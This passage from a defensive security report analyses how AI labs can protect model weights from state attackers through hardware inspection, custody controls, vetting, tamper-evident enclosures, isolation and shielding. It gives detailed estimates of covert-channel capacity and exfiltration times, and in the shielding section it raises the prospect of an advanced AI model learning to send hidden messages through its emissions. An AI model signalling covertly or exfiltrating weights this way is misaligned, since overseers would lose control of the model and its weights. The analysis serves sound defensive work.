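The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for most of these activities but doesn't specify how extensive they should be. Its most specific control, SR-5(2), is a sample test of accelerators' security features, which can't rule out that someone has added something. More functional testing doesn't solve this. If a hardware Trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

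Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing. The underlying NIST control, SR-10, allows an organisation to inspect at random, at a set frequency or when something looks suspicious, such as a change in packaging, factory location or seller. The draft doesn't choose among these options or specify what share of units to inspect, how often, or the minimum sensitivity of the tests, so a lab could X-ray two servers a year and claim to have followed the advice.

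SR-11 is about counterfeits. It recommends lists of approved sellers and manufacturers, and mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which private companies can use only if they have government contracts. These measures reduce the risk from careless or fraudulent suppliers but don't address genuine parts that a state has altered. SA-11 calls for a system's developer to test it, including by physical inspection, but if a state controls the developer, someone else must also check the system.

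A lab can make SR-10 useful by specifying, for each type of equipment, the number of altered units it wants to be able to detect, the inspection method, the sensitivity it has measured with planted units, and the share of units it will therefore inspect. It should treat SR-5(2) as a check on the vendor's security features and not lower its estimate of tampering based on that check.

### Government inspection laboratories

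Few companies can afford a full set of reference units, X-ray scanners, electron microscopes and staff who know what state implants look like. A shared laboratory could spread the cost. The NSA did something similar in GUNMAN when it trained other agencies to inspect their own equipment.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay in a collection from the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to prepare the United States to protect AI systems at SL5. The government would make its anti-tamper technology easier for companies to use. Either the cyber security agency CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run testbeds for penetration testing, side-channel analysis and intrusion attempts on AI hardware. The Commerce Department would track components from manufacture to deployment, including the shipping routes and handling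 steps where someone could tamper with them.

The testbeds would mainly show how well a type of hardware resists attack. That is valuable, but to check a particular shipment for an implant, the laboratory would also need reference units and a steady flow of samples from customers. The map of shipping routes would help labs decide which deliveries to inspect most closely. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for enough security themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a compromise and fear falling behind competitors. The same argument applies to inspection.

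Germany has publicly funded research on detecting hardware tampering. *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study for the federal information security agency (BSI), evaluates detection methods through experiments and a literature review. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study for Cyberagentur, another federal agency, reviews ways to detect malicious changes to hardware. The Federal Criminal Police Office also took part in the 2023 chip-imaging experiment. These are research projects, so an AI lab can't send them a server to inspect.

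Sharing results could help as much as sharing equipment. Suppose a state alters ten servers, two at each of five labs, and every lab inspects 26% of its servers with perfect sensitivity. Each lab has a 45% chance of finding one of its own altered servers, but the chance that at least one lab finds one is 95%. If labs immediately warn each other of any finding, every lab has a 95% chance of learning about the tampering.

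A central laboratory also has drawbacks. A state that recruited one of its inspectors could get altered equipment approved for several companies at once, and shipping servers there gives attackers another chance to tamper with them. Some buyers would have reason to distrust the government that runs it, especially AI labs outside the United States that consider American agencies possible attackers. AI labs could avoid much of this by inspecting equipment on their own sites and sharing only reference images, test-unit designs and warnings.

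## Controlling who can touch the hardware

An inspection can't protect a server from anyone who reaches it afterwards. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting an altered server past the inspectors at the loading dock, and a 30% chance of altering one later during a repair. The attacker will wait for the repair, so a better X-ray scanner at the dock won't help. The lab needs unbroken custody, which means controlling who can reach the hardware from factory to disposal and keeping records that would expose any gap in that control.

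### From the factory to disposal

Thiergart and colleagues reprint a NIST control on tamper protection, SR-9(1), that covers a system's whole life, including delivery, maintenance and disposal. Their own guidance on it deals only with the chip maker's design, manufacturing and integration. A lab therefore has to write its own rules for the later stages, perhaps along these lines:

| Stage | Control | Record | Sign of a break |
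|---|---|---|---|
| Factory to dock | Sealed crates, known carrier, agreed route | Serial numbers, photographs of seals, time of each handover | A different seal, or hours that no handover explains |
| Storage | Locked and alarmed cage that nobody enters alone | Entry log and regular stock counts | An entry without a work order, or a unit in the wrong place |
| Building work | Escorted contractors; a check before walls and floors close | Drawings and photographs of cables and pipes | Equipment that isn't in the drawings |
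| Installation | Two vetted people; comparison with arrival photographs | Serial number, rack position, names and time | A serial number that isn't on the delivery list |
| Maintenance | Two vetted people; spares from the lab's own inspected stock | Repair ticket, old and new serial numbers, photographs | A changed part or seal without a ticket |
| Disposal | Destruction on site of any part that could hold data | Serial numbers and two witnesses | A part that left service but has no destruction record |

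A break in custody usually appears as a mismatch between two records, so different teams should keep them. The training software can supply one of these records, because a server that someone switches off drops out of the job. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that identifies the server responsible for a stalled run, and it was right in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that they caused deliberately. A server is worth inspecting if it lost power while people were in the hall and has no repair ticket. An attacker can avoid this check by working during a genuine repair, so staff should also photograph the open server before they close it.

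The lab can use gaps in the records to decide which units to inspect again before they enter service. A gap doesn't prove tampering, because most late lorries are delayed for ordinary reasons.

Custody is often weakest while a site is under construction. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, reports that perimeter systems sometimes don't work until after a data centre has opened, so owners have to rely on temporary measures. Some operators discover only after the warranty expires that key parts of their security systems are missing or wrongly installed. A lab could refuse to accept servers until the doors, alarms and cameras have passed a test.

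The SL5 draft applies its strictest access rules in "Red Zones", areas where people or machines may process or store protected information. A hall of new servers that don't yet hold weights might fall outside that definition, even though it would be a good place for an attacker to plant an implant. The lab should apply the Red Zone rules from the day the first server arrives.

### The SL5 draft's rules for the site

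The draft bases its Red Zones on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through. The design prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and includes soundproofing and radio shielding. Fences and controlled areas around the zone give guards a chance to detect intruders before they reach it.

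Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, more than one identity check, and sensors that detect a second person following the first (control PE-3(8)). Other sensors cover the entry points and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A running server has unencrypted weights in its memory and can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems right for a machine hall.

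Alarms do little against someone who is allowed into a Red Zone. Control PE-2(3) lets only people with the highest level of private vetting enter unescorted, and it requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including the vendor's technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the lab logs everything they do.

Governments use similar rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires agencies to log and escort any visitor to a top secret area who isn't on the list for unescorted access. *Technical Specifications SCIF Construction*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires a record of who disarmed the alarm. That record would help an AI lab too, because an insider entering a hall at night has to get past the alarm first.

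An escort needs to understand the technician's work. Someone from the security team can stop a technician from wandering off, but may not notice that the new network card differs from the old one. At least one of the two people present should know what the inside of the server ought to look like.

### Five levels of vetting

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and obligations increase with each level. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the background form for US security clearances, and the lab checks it using sources a private company can lawfully consult.

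| Level | Obligations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | More monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; acceptance of the two-person rule for critical operations | Interviews with the employee and with referees |
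| SenL-5 | Special rules for people with custody of weights; restrictions after leaving the job | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of sensitive systems, and new screening every 13 months |

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they describe private vetting as "inherently limited". Whether it is adequate is one of their main open questions, and they say labs may need government help to counter the threat assumed in the paper. They are also unsure how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

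A government accredits the rooms used for its own secrets, but under the draft the lab's chief security officer or site security manager certifies the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether certification by the lab's own staff gives meaningful assurance. It would give more if the person signing didn't report to anyone responsible for opening the site on time, or if an outside team with the right to publish its findings checked the work.

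### How many repairs need two vetted people

Suppose a cluster has $N$ accelerators and $r$ is the yearly number of failures per accelerator that require someone to touch the machine. The number of visits a day is

$$\frac{N\,r}{365}.$$

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that rate applies to servers with eight accelerators each, $r$ is between 3% and 7.5%. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then need 8 to 21 visits a day.

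Other figures are of the same order or higher. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, say that a 0.01% failure rate guarantees daily failures in a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. If that is a daily rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have 10 failures a day. The estimate by Salpekar and colleagues works out to 80 interruptions a day, of which about 62 would involve hardware if the share is 78%, as in their smaller run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes, or 48 a day.

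Many interruptions are resolved without anyone visiting the hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Meta's 62 daily hardware failures, 17 to 48 would remain. Some of those need only a reset. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), one type of GPU error required a full reboot, which put a server out of use for 23 hours in one incident but needed no new parts.

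A reasonable planning figure is 20 visits a day. If each visit takes two people three hours, the work requires 120 person-hours a day, or 15 eight-hour shifts. With each person working 220 days a year, the lab needs about 25 SenL-5 technicians. That is a modest number for a cluster that costs billions of dollars, although a site with a million accelerators would need 250.

Installation is harder to staff than maintenance. At the same three hours and two people per server, installing 12,500 servers would take 75,000 person-hours. To finish in 90 days, the lab would need about 104 people at work every day, seven times the maintenance load. It could vet temporary staff early or install the weight enclave first under the full rules.

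The two-person rule makes a single recruited technician much less useful to a state, but two recruits could still tamper with a server when they are paired together. With 25 technicians there are 300 possible pairs, so if the lab pairs people at random for 20 visits a day, two recruits will work together about once every 15 days. The lab can reduce this risk by having someone from another team compare the repaired server with its earlier photographs before it returns to service. That person should choose which covers to open.

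A lab would do better to train its own vetted staff to replace whole parts, with the vendor advising from outside the hall, than to rely on vendor technicians. Vetted staff would have to spend time escorting those technicians, and repairs could be delayed. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training platform with about 2,000 accelerators, attributes slow repairs mainly to outside servicing schedules.

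Spare servers can reduce the pressure to let people in immediately. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes clusters that swap in a standby server and try automated tests and repairs before sending anyone. If the lab saved the repairs that still needed a person for one guarded session a week, up to 140 servers, or 1.1% of the cluster, would be waiting. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost for a large cloud company at $250,000 per H100 server, including networking and storage, so the spares would cost $35 million. The number of repairs stays the same, but the hall is empty for most of the week, so any movement outside the session is suspicious.

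Keeping failed parts is probably more expensive. At 20 failures a day, the lab would have to destroy about 7,300 parts a year instead of returning them to the vendor. If every part were an accelerator costing an eighth of a $190,000 server, this would cost about $170 million a year. Many will be cables or drives, so the actual cost is lower. Before signing the purchase contract, the lab should still negotiate the right to keep failed parts.

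### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal visibly breaks or changes when someone opens the equipment it's on. Staff photograph the seal when they apply it and later compare it with the photo. A seal doesn't stop anyone or raise an alarm, so if staff check it once a month, an intrusion may go unnoticed for a month. Each of the 20 daily repairs also breaks a seal, so the lab can spot unauthorized breaks only if it matches every new seal to a repair ticket.

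A proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing their work. Each accelerator would have a processor that checks that agreed rules are followed, and a secure enclosure to prevent tampering. In *Part II* of a three-part study of the proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials.

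They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but don't discuss how long it takes or what skill it requires. They argue that someone who tampered with a large share of a data centre's accelerators this way would probably still get caught. This argument works better for treaty inspectors than for a lab. If each defeated seal carries an independent 5% chance of giving the attacker away, a country that defeats 100 has a 99.4% chance of getting caught, but a spy who needs to alter only one server has a 5% chance.

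Camera records make it harder to defeat a seal because the attacker also has to explain the visit. The pictures have to be good enough, however, and the Security Industry Association complains about cameras mounted 18 feet up that operators still expect to recognise faces. For detecting tampering, a view of the technician's hands and the open server is at least as useful as a view of the face.

The SL5 draft complicates the use of security cameras because its control SC-15(3) bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones. The control is about meeting and collaboration devices, so it may not be meant to cover security cameras, but the draft makes no exception for them. The ban is reasonable because a camera in the hall could itself be an implant or record a screen. A lab could install permanent cameras outside the doors and, inside, use wired cameras that face only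 the racks and send footage to an isolated recorder. The Task Force should clarify whether its rule allows this arrangement.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Some enclosures erase secrets when they detect an intrusion. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes the measurement. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps them running if someone disconnects the power.

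The enclosure can also generate the key from tiny physical variations in its wall, which is called a physically unclonable function. Damage to the wall then destroys the key without a battery. If the accelerator signs its attestation reports with that key, opening the enclosure makes attestation fail, which would reveal some of the tampering that attestation otherwise misses. It wouldn't reveal changes made before the enclosure was closed. Petrie and Aarne add that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless faster sensors back it up.

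The FIPS 140-3 standard grades protection against physical tampering. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that level 2 requires evidence of tampering and an opaque covering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone tampers with its covers or doors, and level 4 adds further requirements. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with level 4 certification. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device.

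Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. In a guarded hall, however, an enclosure only has to hold out until guards arrive. They suggest each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal. If a missing signal brought guards within five minutes, the attacker would have to defeat the enclosure silently or very quickly.

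AI accelerators are much harder to enclose than a small cryptographic device because they produce so much heat. Each chip can give off up to 1,200 watts, so the accelerators alone in a 72-chip rack can give off about 86 kilowatts. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can let coolant pipes through its wall, or keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the boundary. These are proposals without the track record of the level 4 devices.

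Repairs are the other difficulty. If an enclosure holds $n$ accelerators and failures are independent, the chance of a year without a repair is about $e^{-nr}$. With $r$ at 5%, in the middle of IBM's range, the results are:

| Contents of one enclosure | Chance of a year without opening it |
|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 95% |
| Server with 8 accelerators | 67% |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | 3% |

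Petrie and Aarne point out that large enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around one model of chip. They suggest leaving some accelerators idle so that a sealed rack can survive a few failures. By the same calculation, a rack with seven spares among its 72 accelerators has a 97% chance of lasting a year if only accelerators fail. Spare accelerators don't help when other parts fail, such as the copper backplane that links the accelerators in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that this backplane was still unreliable after extensive testing.

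If each of 12,500 server enclosures wrongly erases its keys once every ten years, the lab will have three or four false alarms a day to investigate, and staff will soon stop treating alarms as attacks.

Sealing each server looks more practical than sealing a whole rack. Technicians could replace a failed server without opening it, then repair it in a separate guarded workshop, where there is time for photographs and an X-ray. The backplane, pipes and power connections would still depend on the two-person rule. A manufacturer would have to build the enclosure, and control SR-9 in the SL5 draft doesn't specify one. It calls for protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data and leaves the mechanism to each lab's risk assessment. A lab should therefore write the type of enclosure, its false-alarm rate and its repair procedure into the purchase contract.

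### What needs a government

A lab can build the doors, hire the guards and keep the records by itself, but it most needs help with vetting staff. A private investigator can talk to former employers and search court records but can't normally find out whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of the draft's vetting control, offers labs two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. This provides the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The other is the private five-level system, which would still benefit greatly from information the government shares.

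Nuclear regulation offers a model between the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies with larger quantities of radioactive material to run an access authorisation programme before they let anyone in unescorted. Companies run these programmes themselves, to a standard set by law. A similar rule for frontier AI sites could also settle which kinds of staff monitoring are legal, so that each lab doesn't have to work it out state by state.

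Government accreditation of Red Zones would answer the doubt about self-certification. Governments may also know more about defeating enclosures than anyone outside government. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with better defences than those on the market. Work on standards has started. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that NIST's draft responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. But the draft doesn't cover buildings or personnel, so labs planning sites now can't wait for it.

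### Whether the rules slow research too much

Few researchers ever need to touch a server, and 25 technicians and some spare machines can handle the repairs. The objection that researchers can't work at full speed in a windowless room with a chaperone therefore isn't very strong for the machine hall.

The objection is much stronger for offices. The SL5 draft puts every access point to its protected network inside a Red Zone, including desks in remote offices, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Read literally, the draft would require a lab with 1,000 researchers on that network to vet all of them to the highest level or escort them all day. Moving their experiments out of the weight enclave doesn't help, because the rest of the network is in Red Zones too. A lab that hadn't started vetting would also struggle to meet the Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within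 six months.

The later version of the vetting control refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which is a better place for the strictest rule. People who can open a machine that holds weights should need SenL-5 vetting and a partner. People who only use a terminal could have a lower level of vetting, with tighter limits on what the terminal can do. A state might then recruit a researcher more easily, but that researcher couldn't alter the hardware.

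Responding to suspected tampering can take more time than the daily routine. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. A manager who has to stop a large training run because of one broken seal will be tempted to call the break an accident. The lab should decide in advance which signs of tampering require removing a server, and give the security team authority to remove it without asking the people in charge of the run.

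We can still only guess how much these controls would slow a lab. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. Timing ordinary repairs and research tasks in them would show which rules slow work the most, before anyone builds a real one.

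## Isolating the cluster so that an implant gains little

Some altered hardware may get past the inspectors and guards, so a lab should plan as if one of its servers already contains an implant, and work out what the implant could receive and send. Isolation can limit an implant even if nobody knows where it is or what it looks like. In the risk estimate, isolation lowers $e$, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the lab finds the tampering.

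### Routes in and out

| Route | Main measure | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | No outside connection; a hardware cap on outgoing data | Data hidden in legitimate output, up to the cap |
| Management network | Same boundary and same cap as the main network | The same |
| Radio | Shielded racks and rooms, radio sensors, no wireless devices | Very weak signals out; strong signals in |
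| Power lines | Filters, and batteries that smooth the power draw | Slow signals |
| Coolant, pipes and racks | Gaps that stop sound and electrical signals | Little, if nobody bridges the gaps |
| Removed media and parts | Encryption of media; destruction of failed parts on site | Data hidden on media that staff have to move |
| Incoming data and updates | A separate area for checking them before import | A command disguised as ordinary data |

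Staff can easily overlook the management network because they think of it as a maintenance tool. If the management controllers of the most sensitive servers connect to a less protected network, an implant can bypass a cap on the main network. Remote access for a vendor's engineers creates the same problem, so the lab should take their advice by telephone and export only the logs they need.

### The air gap and the weight enclaves

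The SL5 draft describes a network with no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including offices where researchers work. The network contains weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run and where Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly to each other.

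Data that an implant gets out of an enclave therefore reaches only the wider SL5 network, and the attacker needs another way to take it outside. A recruited researcher at a remote office could provide one, so a state that combines an implant with an insider may find it much easier to get data out of the network than out of the enclave.

The restriction to one building hinders training most, because any transfer above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, could instead exchange updates once a day by delivering drives.

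They have also not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The choice affects covert channels because neighbouring racks may share power, coolant and air. A lab that can't yet choose should at least avoid running an enclave's pipes and power cables through less protected areas.

### How low the cap has to be

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this cap to prevent theft even if nobody notices an attempt. If the cap allows $c$ bytes a day and a copy of the model takes up $W$ bytes, stealing it through that boundary takes at least

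$$T=\frac{W}{c}$$

days. The draft gives no value for $c$ and lists the choice of threshold as an open question. It also assumes that models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and calls for other controls if they aren't.

A large public service doesn't satisfy that assumption. If it produces 100 billion tokens a day at 2 bytes each, its output is 200 GB a day, and an attacker who could use all of it could send out 2 TB of weights in ten days. Customers would notice if every answer turned into nonsense, but an attacker who could hide data in 5% of the output would still finish in 200 days.

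The assumption may also fail for an AI lab that automates its research, which is the draft's main use case. The table compares four cases, including 100,000 AI researchers that each write 50 tokens a second, and assumes that the attacker can use all the output. The last column uses the 290 GB compressed copy from the earlier discussion of theft. That size is a guess based on small models.

| What crosses the boundary | Data per day | Time to steal 2 TB | Time to steal 290 GB |
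|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, 100 billion tokens | 200 GB | 10 days | 1.5 days |
| Everything the AI researchers write | 864 GB | 2.3 days | 8 hours |
| 1% of what the AI researchers write | 8.6 GB | 231 days | 34 days |
| Results for 1,000 people, 1 MB each | 1 GB | 5.5 years | 290 days |

To keep the compressed copy safe for two years, the cap would have to be about 0.4 GB a day, or 37 kbit/s. That would carry the full output of only 46 of the AI researchers.

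Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a low cap. The lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and combine results before sending them out. A protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out. These ideas seem workable, but they put more machines and software inside the enclave, where an implant would be closest to the weights.

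A single cap also has to cover all the enclaves that hold the same model. If five enclaves each allow 0.4 GB a day, an attacker with an implant in every one could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in five months instead of two years.

The cap's security also depends on the hardware that enforces it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes tests of bandwidth limits on AI accelerators. The limits are meant to let an AI treaty block training while allowing inference. The paper also mentions a 2026 Amodo prototype that limits each server tray's bandwidth with a data processing unit, a kind of programmable network card. Anyone who can change the card's firmware can raise the limit. A link that physically can't run faster than the cap is safer, though the lab would need new equipment to raise the cap later.

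### Research clusters and public services

Caps suit research clusters better than public services because the lab controls both ends of the link. It can show researchers summaries instead of raw output, and delay a large transfer for a day while somebody checks it. A public service has to answer millions of strangers within seconds, and some of them may be working for the attacker.

A cluster that follows the draft can't serve the public, since the draft bans outside connections. If the lab sells access to the same model, it needs another copy of the weights on a connected network, and a state will probably target that copy. Weight enclaves are therefore most valuable for unreleased models. For a released model, the lab should spend the money first on the sites that serve customers.

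### Two encryptors between sites

Where the SL5 network spans several sites, Thiergart and colleagues follow the NSA's "Rule of Two" and require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each connection. Each device must meet at least level 3 of the FIPS 140-3 standard, though the draft leaves open whether that is enough or labs need the NSA-certified encryptors available to governments and their contractors.

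A compromised outer device receives only data that the inner device has already encrypted. A compromised inner device has access to the original data, but the outer device encrypts everything it sends. The inner device could still signal to someone monitoring the cable by varying the timing or size of its messages, which encryption doesn't hide. Sending equal-sized messages at a constant rate, with meaningless data when there is nothing to send, would remove most of this channel.

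The two devices also have to contain different components. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers of the encryptor, so two products with the same network chip would still count as coming from different suppliers. If each device has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. If they also share a chip that has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, that figure rises fivefold, to about 1.25%. A lab should therefore compare the devices' parts lists as well as their manufacturers.

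The draft also requires enclave traffic that leaves the secure area to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when encrypted. Government rules for secret facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule makes it harder for an attacker to observe message timing or to record encrypted data in the hope of obtaining a key later. But conduit is practical only between nearby buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states.

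### What 100 dB of shielding does

The draft requires shielded racks for enclave systems that process protected models, with an attenuation of 100 decibels (dB) from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The reasons it gives are that states can extract information from electromagnetic emissions, and that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying them. Attenuation in decibels is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{P_\text{inside}}{P_\text{outside}},$$

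where the two $P$s are the signal's power before and after it passes through the shield. A 100 dB shield reduces the power by a factor of ten billion, so a 1-watt signal comes out at a tenth of a nanowatt.

Even a 100 dB shield can let through enough signal for a slow message. A channel can carry at most $B\log_2(1+S/N)$ bits per second, where $B$ is its bandwidth in hertz and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the only noise is the unavoidable thermal noise at room temperature, a 1-milliwatt implant transmitting at 1 GHz through the shield to a receiver 10 metres away, with simple antennas, is limited to about 200 bits per second. That is enough to send an encryption key in under two seconds. A 1-watt implant could send 200 kbit/s and would need about two and a half years to send 2 TB.

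These are theoretical limits, and a hall full of computers has far more radio noise, so real speeds would be much lower. A shielded room around the racks would reduce them further. With another 40 dB of shielding, the 1-milliwatt implant would need about three and a half hours to send a key. Because a key can still get through, the lab also needs radio sensors inside the shield, where an implant's signal is strongest. The draft bans wireless devices, which makes an implant's signal easier to spot because no legitimate device should be transmitting.

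Keeping commands out is harder than keeping data in. An implant has to be small and use little power, but someone outside the building can use a transmitter a million times as powerful, and a command may be only a few bits long. Radio sensors outside the shield could detect the signal, although staff would have to distinguish it from ordinary broadcasts.

### Where the 100 dB comes from

Thiergart and colleagues cite the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. The specification requires 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz for the filters on power lines and sets separate requirements for the enclosure itself. The *In Compliance* article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* describes rooms built to the specification as providing 100 dB up to 10 GHz, with other targets for electric and magnetic fields at low frequencies. The draft may therefore require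 more than the specification does at low frequencies.

The difference matters because thin metal hardly stops low-frequency magnetic fields. ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026) lists 100 dB at 10 GHz for one commercial shielded rack, but only 10 dB for magnetic fields at 1 kHz, which lets a tenth of the power through. For another rack, ETS-Lindgren (2026) lists a maximum of 80 dB, and 60 dB at 10 GHz. Neither rack would meet the draft's requirement as written. Channels can carry the least data at low frequencies, so relaxing the requirement there would weaken protection for weights only slightly. The draft already includes an open question about whether a reduced specification would be enough.

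Power and cooling are bigger obstacles. The 5260 rack's 120-volt, 30-amp supply provides 3.6 kilowatts, while the accelerators alone in a 72-chip rack can use about 86 kilowatts. A shielded AI rack needs much larger openings for power, coolant and optical fibre, and the signal escapes through them. The solid wall is rarely the weak point, because a millimetre of steel absorbs more than 1,000 dB at 800 MHz, according to MIRI's figures.

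In the NSA's acceptance tests, testers measure around the whole door frame and at every air duct, filter and accessible joint, and the lowest result counts as the enclosure's attenuation. The builder must guarantee that level for at least five years. Technicians often open AI racks for repairs, and each opening can wear or dirty the door seal. A lab should therefore repeat the door test after repairs instead of relying on the result from delivery.

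### One-way links

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an optical data diode in which the sending side has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving side has a sensor but no laser. Inspectors can check these simple parts far more easily than a firewall, which contains a processor and software. The receiver can't request missing data, so the sender has to include extra data for correcting errors.

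A diode that points into a training cluster suits training, which needs far more data in than out. The lab could import text and software through the diode and send results out over a separate link with a low cap. An implant then couldn't send anything out over the fast link, though it could still receive commands through it. A diode that points outwards couldn't replace the cap, because it would let weights out as readily as results.

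The SL5 draft doesn't require diodes, though the NIST text it reprints mentions one-way hardware as an option. The draft already keeps the SL5 network physically separate from the area where staff screen outside data, and the most natural place for a diode is between the two.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

In August 2026, RAND proposed an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The facility is divided into partitions and uses data diodes, and mathematical proofs cover the protocols by which the partitions exchange data. The design extends from the overall concept down to the circuits and includes only the features that the facility needs. An implant in one partition can reach only that partition's data and send only the messages that the protocol allows.

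Comer and Young (2026) had presented a closely related approach in March, in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started with a generic data centre, removed every step and feature it could do without, and defined what each remaining controller was allowed to do. Their data centre has fixed software, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and no networking. It runs intermittently, so users have to tolerate delays. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

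That conclusion seems right for an implant, because a general-purpose server contains many parts that the job doesn't need, and each could hide an implant or give it a route out. But the restrictions make these facilities a poor fit for most of a lab's work. Researchers who change their code every day can't work with fixed software, though it is acceptable for running a finished model. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design protects only trained models, so the training cluster still needs its own isolation, and the lab has to move the weights safely from one to the other.

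The mathematical proofs also can't rule out a hardware Trojan, because they cover the design and not the finished chip. The lab could make a Trojan easier to find by using small, purpose-built circuits made with older processes, whose features are easier to inspect. Those processes can't produce a modern accelerator, but they could produce a device that only checks and forwards messages.

### Retrofitting an existing cluster

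Most labs already own clusters that weren't designed for isolation. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. MIRI's May 2026 proposal is the most detailed attempt to add it afterwards. It aims to limit all covert channels out of a group of eight racks to a few kbit/s, to stop a state that owns a data centre from secretly breaking an AI treaty.

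The proposal starts with a sheet-metal enclosure around the eight racks and metal sheets between them. Cables, coolant and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Inside, jammers emit radio noise, and sensor antennas monitor for unexpected signals. To detect these signals despite the jamming, the system can briefly pause a jammer at moments that an implant can't predict, or send the sensor an exact copy of the jammer's noise to subtract. In ordinary radios, subtraction has reduced the noise by 39 dB.

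Air gaps and soft mounts stop vibrations from carrying signals between racks, and letting the coolant fall through air into a tank stops sound from travelling through it. Where optical fibres leave the enclosure, equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any signal hidden in unusual wavelengths. Inspectors also arrive unannounced to look for hidden transmitters.

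Power cables are the hardest part to isolate. A filter has to let the 50 or 60 Hz supply through, and MIRI finds that commercial filters typically also pass signals of a few kHz. With a bandwidth of 10 kHz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, each cable could carry about 67 kbit/s. The 64 cables of an eight-rack group could carry 4.3 Mbit/s, enough to move 2 TB in about six weeks. Adding noise to the cables and monitoring for signals beneath it could cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. A lab should ask suppliers for a filter's performance at 1 kHz as well as at radio frequencies.

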